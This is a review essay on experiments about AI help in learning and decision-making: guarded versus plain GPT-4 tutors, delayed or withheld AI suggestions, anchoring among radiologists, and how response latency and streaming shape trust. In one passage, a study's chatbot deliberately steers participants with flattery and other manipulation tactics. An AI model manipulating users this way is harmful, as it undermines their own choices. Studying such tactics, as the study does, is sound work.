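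Bastani and colleagues logged chatbot use only in the classes with AI. Users of plain GPT-4 mostly asked for the answer. Users of the guarded tutor sent more messages, spent 13% more time with it and, over the four lessons, increasingly asked for help or offered their own answers. Nobody recorded what the textbook classes did, and some of those students presumably did little work. The logs therefore show that students put more work into the guarded tutor than into plain GPT-4, but the claim that plain GPT-4 reduced effort below the level without AI rests on the exam. Liu and colleagues recorded skipping, but the comparison that matters comes from after the AI was removed. Chen and colleagues counted requests and messages, which are weak evidence of how hard anyone thought before sending them.

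Contractor and Reyes found that students with AI worked for almost exactly as long as the comparison group, which used 32.6 of its 35 minutes. Asked afterwards how they had spent the time, students with AI reported a smaller share on writing (about 5 percentage points below the comparison group's 53%) and a larger share on reading and searching (about 4 points above its 45%). So ChatGPT shifted some of their time from drafting to reading. They also enjoyed the work more. The time shares come from memory, though, and students had little reason to stop early, since their phones were away and nobody could leave before the 50th minute.

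An experiment with logic puzzles came closest to measuring thought. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had adults use five clues to put six objects in order. The 124 people whose data they analysed worked unaided at first, then for 20 minutes in which some could press a button for help, then unaided again. Each press made a simulated AI, which was always right, reveal the place of one random object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each press deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 points, an amount randomly assigned to each person. The researchers recorded the share of time on each puzzle that people spent working before first asking for help, which they call the solo share.

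People with the cheaper button pressed it 6.7 times on average, against 3.3 for people with the more expensive one. Between the opening and closing phases, the number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 for people with no button, 1.66 for people with the more expensive one and 1.32 for people with the cheaper one. This is the order we would expect if help displaces learners' own effort, but the evidence is weak. Wu and colleagues used a one-sided test and a 10% threshold, and neither the extra presses nor the smaller gain would be statistically significant by the more usual two-sided 5% standard. The evidence on speed was stronger. In the closing phase, the three groups were equally accurate, but people who had had the cheaper button took 112 seconds per puzzle, against 92 for people who had had no button.

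The solo share predicted improvement, but the number of presses did not. If two people each press the button three times, one at once and the other after two minutes of trying, the one who tried first has the higher solo share. In Wu and colleagues' model, an extra minute of solo work out of the 20 was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and about 2.5% shorter solving times at the end. Supporters of an attempt-first rule would hope for this result, but nobody assigned people to try first, and people who are getting better at the puzzles will naturally go longer before asking. The estimate also only just excludes zero.

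### Answers, explanations and what the test asks for

In every study where AI clearly lowered unaided scores, people could get the finished answer to the problem they were working on. The Turkish trial is the best evidence that this access matters, because it tested the same model in the same lessons with and without permission to give solutions. But it can't show which safeguards may have protected the exam scores, because the guarded tutor combined several. It asked for work first, gave hints in small steps, and had access to the correct solution and information about common mistakes.

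The Middlebury students could get finished text too, and 31% of those with access had ChatGPT draft some of it, yet as a group they gained. One difference is that they weren't tested on producing what ChatGPT had written for them. In the fraction and school mathematics experiments, people were practising a procedure that they then had to carry out alone, so when the AI did the practice they had little left to learn from. Someone studying carbon capture is trying to learn facts and how they connect. A clear explanation from ChatGPT helps with that much as a good textbook page does, and the chat logs show that students used ChatGPT most often to ask for explanations. The AI tutor in Fischer and colleagues' experiment, which also accompanied a text, helped too.

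AI help can hurt performance in reading as well as in mathematics. Liu and colleagues' participants did worse on reading questions because the questions required close attention to new texts, and what they had been told about earlier texts didn't help. Contractor and Reyes put their result alongside 22 estimates from 13 other randomized experiments in several subjects. The average effect was a gain of 0.18 sd. They observe that losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains often came from designs that used it as a coach. The studies also differ in many other ways, so this explanation is a reasonable guess that no single experiment established.

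None of these researchers varied how long the AI took to reply. In the Turkish experiment, the guarded tutor did no harm and the plain one did, though both answered equally promptly. Speed may still matter, since a student who had to wait for GPT-4's solution might have started on the problem, but these experiments can't show whether it does. Delaying the solution would not, by itself, have changed its content.

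Limits on how much help the AI gives can also fail. When a student in the proof course asked about a divisibility problem, the chatbot responded with guiding questions. The student replied, "I don't know, tell me," and received the next step, then demanded the answer and received the step after that. The chatbot was following its instructions to avoid complete proofs, at least in the sense that it never gave one in a single message. Another student, who had shown real work on a card-counting problem, was told that their method counted some hands twice, when it had actually left some out. A program that withholds answers still has to identify the student's mistake correctly. Researchers who study tutoring software call the choice between too much help and too little the assistance dilemma.

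### Who chooses to ask

When researchers randomly assign access to AI, participants still choose whether to ask for answers or hints. Much of the common advice about using AI "the right way" rests on comparing people who made different choices.

After their second fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people with GPT-5 how they had used it. The 61% who said they mainly wanted answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who said they wanted hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the unaided group's 77%, and the 12% who said they hadn't used GPT-5 solved 89%. The low score among people who wanted answers may not mean that answers did harm, because people chose how to use GPT-5. Those who didn't use it worked without help, just as the unaided group did, but scored 12 points higher. They were probably more able or keener to begin with, in ways that three easy problems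 at the start didn't reveal, and the people who asked for answers may have been less so.

In the proof course, all students could use the chatbot as much as they chose after the second midterm. Every 100 additional messages were associated with a score about 3 points lower on the third midterm, after controlling for students' second midterm scores and their confidence at the start. Chen and colleagues think that students were getting proof steps from the chatbot without learning to produce them. But struggling students also ask for more help. Among students with the same midterm score, each additional point of self-rated confidence on a seven-point scale was associated with 39% fewer messages. Midterm scores and confidence are unlikely to capture everything that makes a student struggle.

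Results for the feedback tool, which required an attempt, give Chen and colleagues' reading some support. Less confident students also used this tool more, but heavier use didn't go with lower scores. If the chatbot result came only from weak students seeking help, heavier use of the feedback tool should have gone with at least slightly lower scores too. The two tools may still have attracted different kinds of weak student. Because the researchers released both at once, their random assignment can't separate the tools' effects.

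Contractor and Reyes made the same kind of comparison with the Middlebury conversations, using a language model to sort the students who used ChatGPT by whether they had worked with it, mostly by getting explanations, or had it do the work for them. Compared with students who had no AI, those who worked with ChatGPT scored 0.44 sd higher on the immediate test and 0.29 sd higher a week later. Those who had it do the work scored 0.33 sd higher on the immediate test and 0.19 sd higher a week later, though the later difference could be due to chance. Their essays scored well above the comparison group's while they had AI, but that lead disappeared when they wrote alone.

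Contractor and Reyes conclude that the gains last for students who use AI as a tutor and fade for students who have it write for them. The essay results support this better than the test scores do, because the gap in test scores (0.29 versus 0.19) is too small to mean much in a sample of this size. Even the students who had AI write for them didn't end up below their comparison group, unlike the Turkish students who used plain GPT-4.

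Students can misjudge how AI help affects their learning. The Turkish students who did worse after using plain GPT-4 didn't think they had learned less, and users of the guarded tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they hadn't. At Middlebury, students who had studied without AI guessed that it would have raised their later test score by 25 points, when the actual effect was 5 points. Those who had used it guessed about 4 points.

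### When students can stop early

Contractor and Reyes warn that their experiment shows how much students learn per minute with AI, because everyone studied for about the same time. At home, a student who finishes in half the time can stop studying. If AI makes each minute 10% more useful but students study for 30% less time, they learn less overall.

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for this loss of time in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program. From placement test scores and 3.2 million student interactions, they conclude that generative AI has reduced both the time students spend on problems and the knowledge they build. The cause is harder to establish than in an experiment, because a pandemic and many other changes in schooling occurred during those ten years.

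Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months and compared those who began using AI at different times. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose 18% and their homework time fell 30%, but within six months their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Scores on the entrance exams for high school and college fell 18% and 24%, respectively. The full loss took about two years to appear, far longer than any of the experiments lasted.

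The researchers didn't decide who started using AI or when. A student who was losing interest in school might have turned to AI for that reason, and the records would look much the same. But as Contractor and Reyes point out, the losses were concentrated among students whose homework was unusually quick and unusually good, as one would expect if AI had done it.

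## Delaying an AI's recommendation in decision tasks

The experiments with students varied what an AI would provide on request, but not how long it took to reply. Researchers who study decision aids had varied the timing before chatbots reached classrooms. Their participants judged a picture or chose a diagnosis while a program suggested an answer, and the researchers measured whether the final decision was right. Such experiments can show whether a delay makes people think about a suggestion before they accept it, but they are weaker evidence about learning, because the participants weren't trying to learn and the researchers rarely measured it.

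### A slower algorithm

In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) questioned the assumption that software should always respond quickly. A word processor should respond quickly, but it might be worth slowing down a program that helps someone decide whether to release a prisoner on parole. In several studies, some online and some in person, people made simple visual judgements with advice from an algorithm. The researchers varied the algorithm's speed between groups to isolate the effect of speed.

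In *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, a master's thesis on the same studies, Park (2020) reports that people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less when the algorithm was slower. General caution would have led people to reject more of the algorithms' mistakes but also more of their correct answers. Participants instead seem to have become better at telling good algorithms from bad ones. If a delay reliably did this, its only drawback would be the added time. However, the change was smaller for the bad algorithms, which are the ones people need protection from.

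In interviews after the in-person study, people said they used the wait to think about the task and to compare how they reached an estimate with how the algorithm did. But they may have overstated how much they thought, and people in a laboratory have fewer distractions than students at home. The task suited a delay, because anyone can look at a picture again while waiting. The delay may also have changed how much people trusted the advice, regardless of any thinking they did.

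### Three ways to hold back a suggestion

Two years later, Buçinca and colleagues ran the experiment that much subsequent work on cognitive forcing builds on. In several studies, people had accepted an AI's wrong suggestions even when it explained them, though designers had hoped explanations would help people catch its mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general opinion of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of an explanation may raise. If so, the interface has to make people read the explanations.

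Their task was the meal puzzle described earlier, in which people replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Participants used one menu of about ten options to pick the ingredient to remove and a second menu to pick its replacement. A participant who guessed would pick the right ingredient to remove about 10% of the time and the best complete swap about 1% of the time.

The researchers simulated the AI, so they controlled its mistakes. It was right on 75% of the questions. On the others, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing the ingredient with the next-highest amount, even though that ingredient was low in carbohydrates. A person could catch the mistake by looking at the plate and noticing, for example, that the AI had overlooked the rice.

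Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and analysed the answers of 199. Most of the people they dropped had repeatedly chosen to remove ingredients that weren't on the plate. Each participant answered two blocks of 12 scored questions, with a different design in each block. One design had no AI. Two others showed the AI's suggestion immediately, with estimates of how much carbohydrate the swap would save and how similar it would taste. One of these two also showed the AI's confidence level when the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs gave the same suggestion and estimates, but one held them back for 30 seconds, another until the participant had made a first choice, and the third until the participant pressed a button.

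The table gives the percentage of questions on which people identified the main source of carbohydrates. The first two rows are measurements by Buçinca and colleagues, and the last row is calculated from them, as explained below.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| All questions | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| AI right (calculated) | 40 | 72 | 67 |

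When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who saw it immediately found the right ingredient on one in twelve questions, while people without AI found it on about half. Forcing recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points lost, but people in the forcing designs still chose the AI's wrong ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. On the complete swap, which was harder, forcing raised the share of correct answers on these questions from 3% to 9%, half of the 18% that people managed without AI.

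Across all the questions, forcing did not improve performance. The shares who found the main source were 57% and 56%, and the shares who made the best swap were 33% and 35%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Every group with AI also did worse than the AI would have done alone.

The headline result pools the three forcing designs, so it doesn't show whether the 30-second wait works on its own. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the designs on any measure, but each design had only about 44 participants, who each saw just three wrong suggestions under it, so the researchers could have detected only large differences. The wait was also long for such a small task. Participants took about 15 minutes over the whole study, or some 35 seconds for each of its 26 questions including practice, so the wait lasted nearly as long as an average question. A wait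 of five or ten seconds has even less support.

### When forcing pays

The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a small loss in score when it was right cancelled a large gain when it was wrong, and the overall score did not improve.

That loss can be estimated roughly from the averages. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, and r is the percentage of those on which people found the main source. For people who saw suggestions at once, 0.75r + 0.25 × 8 = 56, so r is about 72. For the forcing designs, 0.75r + 0.25 × 27 = 57, so r is about 67. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by about 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right.

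If the AI is right on a share a of all questions, the net effect of forcing is 19(1 − a) − 5a points, which is zero when a = 19/24, or about 79%. People would gain about 5 points from forcing with an AI that is right 60% of the time and lose about 3 points with one that is right 90% of the time.

The 79% break-even point is approximate because it comes from rounded averages. Rounding alone could put it anywhere from about 75% to 84%, and the uncertainty from the small sample is larger. The break-even point also depends on the measure. For the complete swap, the same calculation gives a gain of 6 points against a loss of nearly 5, which lowers it to about 56%. The calculation also assumes that people would treat a more accurate AI as they treated this one, but in other experiments people have relied more on a system that was right more often.

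The calculation also counts all mistakes equally. In many decisions, accepting a wrong suggestion is worse than rejecting a right one. If it were twice as bad, the break-even point for finding the main source would rise from 79% to about 88%. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the extra time, which is added to every question whether or not the AI is right.

Buçinca and colleagues suggested using cognitive forcing only on the small fraction of decisions where it is likely to improve the result, such as those where the AI is uncertain. This requires a system that can detect when the AI might be wrong. If the AI makes a mistake with high confidence, the system would not trigger the pause when people most need it.

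### Who gained, and who disliked it

Buçinca and colleagues also gave their participants four questions from the Need for Cognition scale, which measures how much people enjoy effortful thinking, and split them at the median score. The upper half did better with AI in general, finding the main source on 67% of questions, compared with 44% for the lower half.

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing mostly benefited the upper half and warned that it might widen the gap between the two groups. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of correct complete swaps from 2% to 11% in the upper half and from 3% to 6% in the lower half, though the lower half's increase could be chance. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a similar pattern in a larger experiment on scepticism of ChatGPT's answers, run by researchers at Beijing Normal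 University.

The evidence for unequal benefits in the meal study is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Forcing also helped the lower half find the main source of carbohydrates when the AI was wrong, raising their score from 9% to 26%, and the upper half's rise from 8% to 29% was only slightly larger. Buçinca and colleagues also tested each half separately, and a gain that is significant in one group but not the other doesn't establish that the groups differ, especially when each person saw so few wrong suggestions. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for putting a delay in a tutor, because the students who benefit would be those who already like to think things through.

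The two groups made different kinds of mistakes. When a wrong suggestion appeared immediately, people in the upper half followed it and removed the wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the lower half. People in the lower half more often removed a wrong ingredient that the AI had not named (38% of the time, compared with 16%). Many of them evidently didn't know which ingredient had the most carbohydrate, and they would not have learned this just by being kept from copying the AI.

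Participants also rated each design on five-point scales. They found the forcing designs more complex than the ones that showed suggestions at once (2.95 against 2.64). Average trust and willingness to use the system frequently were slightly lower under forcing, but neither difference was significant in the full sample. Both differences were significant in the upper half for Need for Cognition, the group that gained most from forcing. Their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their willingness to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44, while the lower half's ratings barely changed.

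Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people did best when the AI's suggestions were wrong with the designs they trusted and preferred least. Part of this link may come from the people rather than the designs, since someone who distrusts an AI will rate it lower and reject more of its wrong suggestions whatever the design. Dislike still matters because people can stop using a tool. One interviewee in Communications of the ACM expects doctors and lawyers to tolerate this kind of friction and consumers to abandon software that has it.

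### Deciding first

Buçinca and colleagues included a design in which people chose before seeing the AI's suggestion. They did so because of anchoring, the tendency for the first answer a person sees to pull their later judgement towards it. Choosing first is meant to keep the AI's answer from becoming the anchor.

In an early study supporting the rule, Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) found that people made better predictions when they recorded their own forecast before seeing an algorithm's than when they saw the algorithm's first. Buçinca and colleagues cite this result as a reason to try the design, but Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, describe the improvement as marginal. They also mention a similar earlier experiment led by Fogliato, which found neither anchoring nor any difference in performance.

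These experiments used members of the public, so Fogliato and colleagues studied specialists. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists, all employed by the pet healthcare company Mars, to examine 40 X-ray images of dogs for 33 possible abnormalities. An AI gave each abnormality a score and marked it with a red triangle if the score was 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output alongside the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis, pressed a button to see the output and could then revise their diagnosis.

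Radiologists who saw the red triangles from the start reported 20% of the abnormalities that the AI had scored just below the 60% threshold for a triangle and 48% of those just above it. The AI's scores for the two sets differed by only a few points, so the triangle presumably caused most of the increase. For radiologists who decided before seeing the triangles, the increase was smaller, from 25% to 40%. The difference between the groups came mainly from less serious abnormalities. When the AI marked a finding that needed urgent care, radiologists reported it 67% of the time if they had seen the triangle from the start and 65% if they had decided first.

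Deciding first therefore weakened anchoring on the AI, but it didn't make diagnoses more accurate. The radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start got 91% of findings right and those who decided first got 90%, while the AI alone got 94%. Small differences in accuracy are hard to interpret here, because dogs seldom have most of the abnormalities on the list and anyone could score 93% by reporting none. Fogliato and colleagues also made a more informative comparison, using only the findings on which they expected radiologists to agree, where the correct answer was clearest. When the AI was wrong about these, the radiologists who decided first were right 66% of the time and those who saw its output from the start were right 62% of the time. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96% respectively.

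The pattern is the same as in the meal experiment, with smaller numbers. The same calculation puts the break-even point at about 67%, well below the AI's overall accuracy of 94%. With so few radiologists, the gain of 4 points and the loss of 2 are both uncertain, but the example shows why a rule that reduces reliance on bad advice can still fail to improve decisions overall when the advice is usually good.

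The radiologists who decided first revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, about 5% of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. People also anchor on answers they have committed to. Fogliato and colleagues point to older research in which people found it hard to reverse a decision after putting effort into it, or looked for evidence that they had been right. The radiologists who decided first also found the AI's advice less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

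The rule didn't noticeably slow the radiologists down. Both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image, although individuals varied so much that a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. Making an attempt first takes time, but it may reduce the time needed to consider the AI's suggestion.

Other experiments support the idea that people stick to whichever answer comes first. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares two experiments that varied how much time people had. In one, led by Rastogi, people saw the AI's prediction at the start, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. In the other, led by Cao, people answered before seeing a recommendation, and those with more time were more willing to change their own answer. In both cases, extra time made people less likely to stick to the first answer, whether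 it was theirs or the AI's. Giving people more time this way may be better than locking the suggestion at first, because they have both answers in front of them while they think.

A third experiment, led by Swaroop, put people under time pressure and varied whether they saw the AI's recommendation before or after giving their own answer. Those who saw it first were faster and about as accurate. The review in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes the same trade-off more broadly. People who see the recommendation first tend to be quicker and more confident, but they rely too much on it. Experts who decide first tend to make less use of the AI's advice, even when it is more accurate than they are.

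### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The early studies left open whether holding back a suggestion would help on other tasks and with better AI. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested one version of this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. Eighty people living in Germany judged whether each of 160 pairs of face photographs showed the same person, as a guard does when checking a passport. For half of the pairs, the AI's verdict appeared with the photographs, and for the rest it appeared only if the participant pressed a key. The AI was right 92.5% of the time.

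Overall accuracy was about the same whether people always saw the AI's verdict or had to ask for it. When the AI was right, people did slightly better if they always saw the verdict. When it was wrong, they did somewhat better if they had to ask, but that difference wasn't significant, and the experiment may have had too few wrong verdicts to detect it. We would expect this from the break-even calculation for an AI that is right more than nine times in ten.

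The participants asked for the verdict on only 27% of the pairs. They were more likely to agree with a verdict they had requested than with one that appeared automatically, and wrong verdicts were no less harmful when requested. Letting people choose when to see an answer therefore seems to divide their decisions into those they make alone and those they largely leave to the AI. People who ask for help are usually unsure already, so they are poorly placed to judge the reply.

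Some delays fail because people decide before the recommendation arrives. Mastrianni and colleagues asked 35 surgeons, physicians and other medical staff from six healthcare organizations to make urgent decisions about 12 simulated cases of injured children, such as whether a child needed a blood transfusion. The details of each case arrived gradually, as they do in an emergency room. One simulated AI organized the details on the screen as they came in. Another did this and added a recommendation once all the details had arrived. Participants often chose their answers while the details were still arriving, so the recommendation came too late to shape their first judgement and served as a check on it.

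Participants made more correct decisions with both the organized details and the recommendation than without AI, even though some recommendations were wrong, and they took no longer. Organized details alone made no significant difference. We can't tell from the experiment whether showing the recommendation late helped, because no group received it early. Participants were sharply divided, with some liking having something to check their thinking against and others thinking the recommendations lacked nuance and might bias them. Mastrianni and colleagues also point out that it is hard to decide when to show a recommendation in a real emergency, because the patient's condition keeps changing.

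Designers could require people to show some thinking as well as wait, but recent results aren't very encouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people made choices while talking to a chatbot that tried to steer them with tactics such as flattery. The control group followed the steering 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for people who saw a dismissible warning at the moment of manipulation. People who had to write a response to the same warning followed the steering 63.0% of the time, which was not statistically distinguishable from either other group. The groups were small, so this doesn't prove that writing made the warning less effective, but the extra effort brought no detectable benefit. One suggested but untested explanation is that writing a reply takes attention away from examining the chatbot's message.

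*AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 study by Shrika Vejandla and others of decisions about mental health emergencies, in which cognitive forcing failed to protect people from a biased AI. These results suggest that the protection Buçinca and colleagues found in the meal experiment may not carry over to longer conversations or to different kinds of error. People can see for themselves when an AI overlooks the rice on a plate, but bias and flattery are harder to spot, however long they look.

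What people are asked to think about during a delay seems to matter more than the delay itself. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and then a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered short questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered how the result would change if the AI altered a main step, and a third did both exercises. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the work feel more demanding. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. Participants thought the exercise about altered steps was more helpful, so a designer who relied on their opinions would have chosen a less effective exercise.

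*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested withholding part of the explanation rather than the suggestion. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. All of them got an AI's proposed solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. The partial explanation was meant to make people work out the rest themselves. It reduced their acceptance of wrong solutions compared with no explanation, but the full explanation reduced it more. People high in Need for Cognition again benefited more from the explanations.

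This complicates the meal experiment's premise that explanations don't stop people from accepting an AI's mistakes. An explanation of a route through a network can be easy to check by adding up the distances, but an estimate of flavour similarity has to be taken on trust. Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026), in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, argue that remedies for overreliance have had mixed results because researchers keep adding tools and measuring behaviour without a good account of how people use an AI's output in their thinking. Some remedies make the problem worse by implying that the AI suits the task better than it does.

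Mastrianni and colleagues describe one experiment that did measure learning, in which people made decisions about nutrition. Those who got an AI's explanations without a recommendation learned more than those who had no AI. People who made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation showed no gain in learning. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations alone likely helped because people had to get from the information to the decision themselves.

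That result is important for anyone who hopes that an attempt-first rule will make a tutor's answers instructive, although a recommendation is limited feedback. It shows only what the AI would have chosen, whereas a tutor could tell Ana which term she forgot to multiply. The result also shows where the break-even sum stops applying. In a decision task, accepting a correct suggestion without thinking counts as a success, but for a student it may be a missed chance to practise. A more accurate AI therefore weakens the case for delay in decisions without necessarily weakening it in learning.

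## How people judge answers that arrive slowly

Designers who delay an AI's suggestion want people to think during the wait. But people may also judge the AI by its speed, and so accept its answer more or less readily. This may partly explain why Park and colleagues' slow algorithm worked.

Researchers have proposed four accounts of how people respond to slowness. People might take it as a sign of incompetence, because a program that struggles with a simple job probably does it badly. They might take it as a sign of care, as they would if a doctor paused before answering. They might value a result more when they can see the work behind it, even if the work makes no difference to the result, an effect called the labour illusion. Or waiting may just annoy people or drive them away.

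To tell which account is right, researchers have to vary the speed of answers while keeping the content the same, at least on average. In everyday use, slow and fast answers usually differ in content too, because long answers take longer to write and hard questions tend to get long answers.

### Slow predictions from people and algorithms

Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, ran seven studies with 1,928 participants. In several of them, people imagined working in sales and rated the accuracy of product forecasts. Each forecast came with a note saying whether a colleague or an algorithm called StatCast had made it, and how quickly, such as "immediately" or "after a long pause". The forecasts were random numbers, so the slow ones were no better than the fast ones. Participants read about the delays but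 didn't have to wait through them.

In one of these studies, 486 people rated the accuracy of sales forecasts on a seven-point scale. They rated a slow colleague's forecasts 4.85 and a fast colleague's 3.34. The order reversed for an algorithm, whose slow forecasts got 4.69 and fast ones 4.91, though the gap was much smaller. Efendić and colleagues attribute the reversal to how hard people think the task is. About 80% of participants thought that forecasting sales was difficult for a person, and about the same share thought it was easy for an algorithm. Participants thought that both had worked harder when they were slow, but associated extra effort with accuracy only for the person.

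If this explanation is right, people should judge slow answers more favorably on hard tasks. In two further studies of 100 people each, researchers told participants that some predictions were easy, because plenty of information was available, and that others were very difficult. When the task was difficult, participants rated slow predictions more accurate than fast ones, on average across human and algorithmic predictions. When it was easy, this pattern reversed in one study and disappeared in the other. Only about half of the participants in each study judged an algorithm, so this is weak evidence about algorithms alone.

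Two findings are relevant to a program that students use repeatedly. In a study of football forecasts, 236 people each saw twelve predictions in a row, either all described as fast or all described as slow. The slow algorithm's disadvantage grew from 0.44 points on the first forecast to 0.78 on the last. In another study, 200 people could pick three forecasts and earn five pence for each one that came true. Each forecast was shown with a randomly assigned time, roughly 1 to 3 seconds for fast ones and 11 to 13 seconds for slow ones. Fast forecasts made up 63.5% of the picks.

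People don't always penalize algorithms for being slow, though. In one of two extra studies in the paper's supplement, they rated an algorithm's slow predictions as more accurate than fast ones if they thought it had average expertise.

### Showing the work

Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, had 266 participants search for the same trip on a simulated travel website, which gave everyone the same list of flights. Some got the list at once. Others waited between 10 and 60 seconds with a progress bar, and half of the waiting conditions also displayed the sites that the program was searching and the fares it was finding. On a seven-point scale, people rated the service's value at 5.36 with this display and 4.96 with only the bar. Ratings tended to fall as the wait grew, with or without the display.

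In a second experiment, 118 people tried an instant site and a slow one, then chose between them. When the slow site displayed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after 30 seconds and 23% after 60. People seem to have credited the site with effort and felt grateful for it. Searching 36 sites instead of 3 made no significant difference to the ratings.

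The effect depends on the result being decent. Buell and Norton also built a dating website, which gave some people a match with an unattractive photograph. Those who first watched a 15-second display of work rated the service at 2.47, compared with 3.24 for those who got such a match instantly. If the same holds for tutoring, a student may think even less of a confusing explanation after watching the tutor work on it.

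Many chatbots now display some "thinking" before they reply. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, had people tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. Some saw a short statement of the chatbot's intentions for five seconds before its advice appeared, and others saw none. The researchers used the same instructions to generate the advice in every group. People found the chatbot competent and trustworthy when the statement emphasized expertise, and warm and caring when it emphasized emotional support. Those who saw no statement thought the chatbot had made little effort. The statements described only the chatbot's aims, so they gave people no way to check whether its advice was good.

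### A pause before the first word

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, studied delays during which the screen showed only a pulsing cursor. They had 240 American adults use a chatbot based on GPT-4o for three short tasks, such as brainstorming slogans or improving a reply to a friend. The first word of each reply appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, and the rest followed at a fixed pace. The replies were generated live, so the groups read different text, but random assignment should have made it equally good on average.

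People who waited 2 seconds for replies rated their thoughtfulness at 5.76 out of 7, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. The 2-second group also rated the replies as slightly less useful than the 9-second group did. The wait didn't affect ratings of trust, clarity and the other qualities, the number of messages people sent, or how demanding they found the work.

The result for thoughtfulness is small but plausible. One weakness is that Tan and colleagues dropped 63 people whose typical wait ran more than 20% over its assigned length. That margin is 0.4 seconds in the 2-second group and 4 seconds in the 20-second group, so the rule may have removed different kinds of people from each group.

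The researchers also asked the 140 people who had noticed a delay how it affected them. Nearly half said it made little or no difference, and 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Only 5 people, all in the 9-second groups, described using the time productively, such as by rereading the instructions or planning their next question. Self-reports probably miss some of the thinking people did.

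People are less patient in spoken conversation. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had people talk to virtual reality characters that replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Longer delays gave people a worse impression of the characters, especially beyond 4 seconds. It helped when the character touched its chin and said something like "Hmm, let's see", but a loading icon made no significant difference.

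How people react to a delay also depends on their experience with chatbots. *Opposing Effects of Response Time* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2022) reports a laboratory study of 202 people comparing a chatbot that replied instantly with one that paused. The pause made the chatbot seem more like a social partner to people who had never used one, which increased their interest in using it again. It had the opposite effect on experienced users, who probably include most students today.

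### The same words, shown at once or written out

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait*, found a natural experiment in which the wording of the answers stayed the same. On compar:IA, a French government website, visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed chatbots side by side and can vote for the better one. In March 2026 the site began to reuse old answers to save money. When a model had recently answered the same question, the software decided at random whether to request a new answer or replay a stored one.

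Visitors saw new answers stream in as the model wrote them, over a median of 4.3 seconds. Replayed answers appeared in full in a median of 0.3 seconds. The developers had meant replays to appear gradually too, but a software bug cut the pauses short.

Replaying a stored answer all at once lowered its chance of winning a decisive (non-tied) vote by 25.8 percentage points compared with a new answer to the same question. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also looked at 265 stored texts that had received decisive votes in both forms, and found that the same text won 57% of these votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared at once. This comparison wasn't randomized, but it rules out the slight differences in wording that the first, randomized comparison allowed.

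Voters explained their choices as if the content had differed. They were more likely to call the replayed text superficial or incorrect and less likely to call it complete. The site's designers had instead expected fast answers to seem more fluent and reliable.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng can't tell whether people valued the visible effort or just found streaming text easier to follow. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025), an experiment on AI writing tools, somewhat supports the second explanation, because people were most comfortable when text appeared at about their reading speed. The questions on compar:IA were also mostly short and common, such as asking for the capital of France, but the penalty was at least as large for long answers as for short ones.

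### What a longer wait costs

The replay result concerns how text appears on the screen. To study the length of the wait, Chen, Zhu and Zheng used 324,029 conversations on the same site in which both answers streamed. Hard questions can take longer to answer, so they looked for delays with another cause. When a company's servers are busy, its model answers everyone more slowly. The researchers therefore used the speed of a model's answers to other visitors on the same day to isolate the part of each delay unrelated to the visitor's own question.

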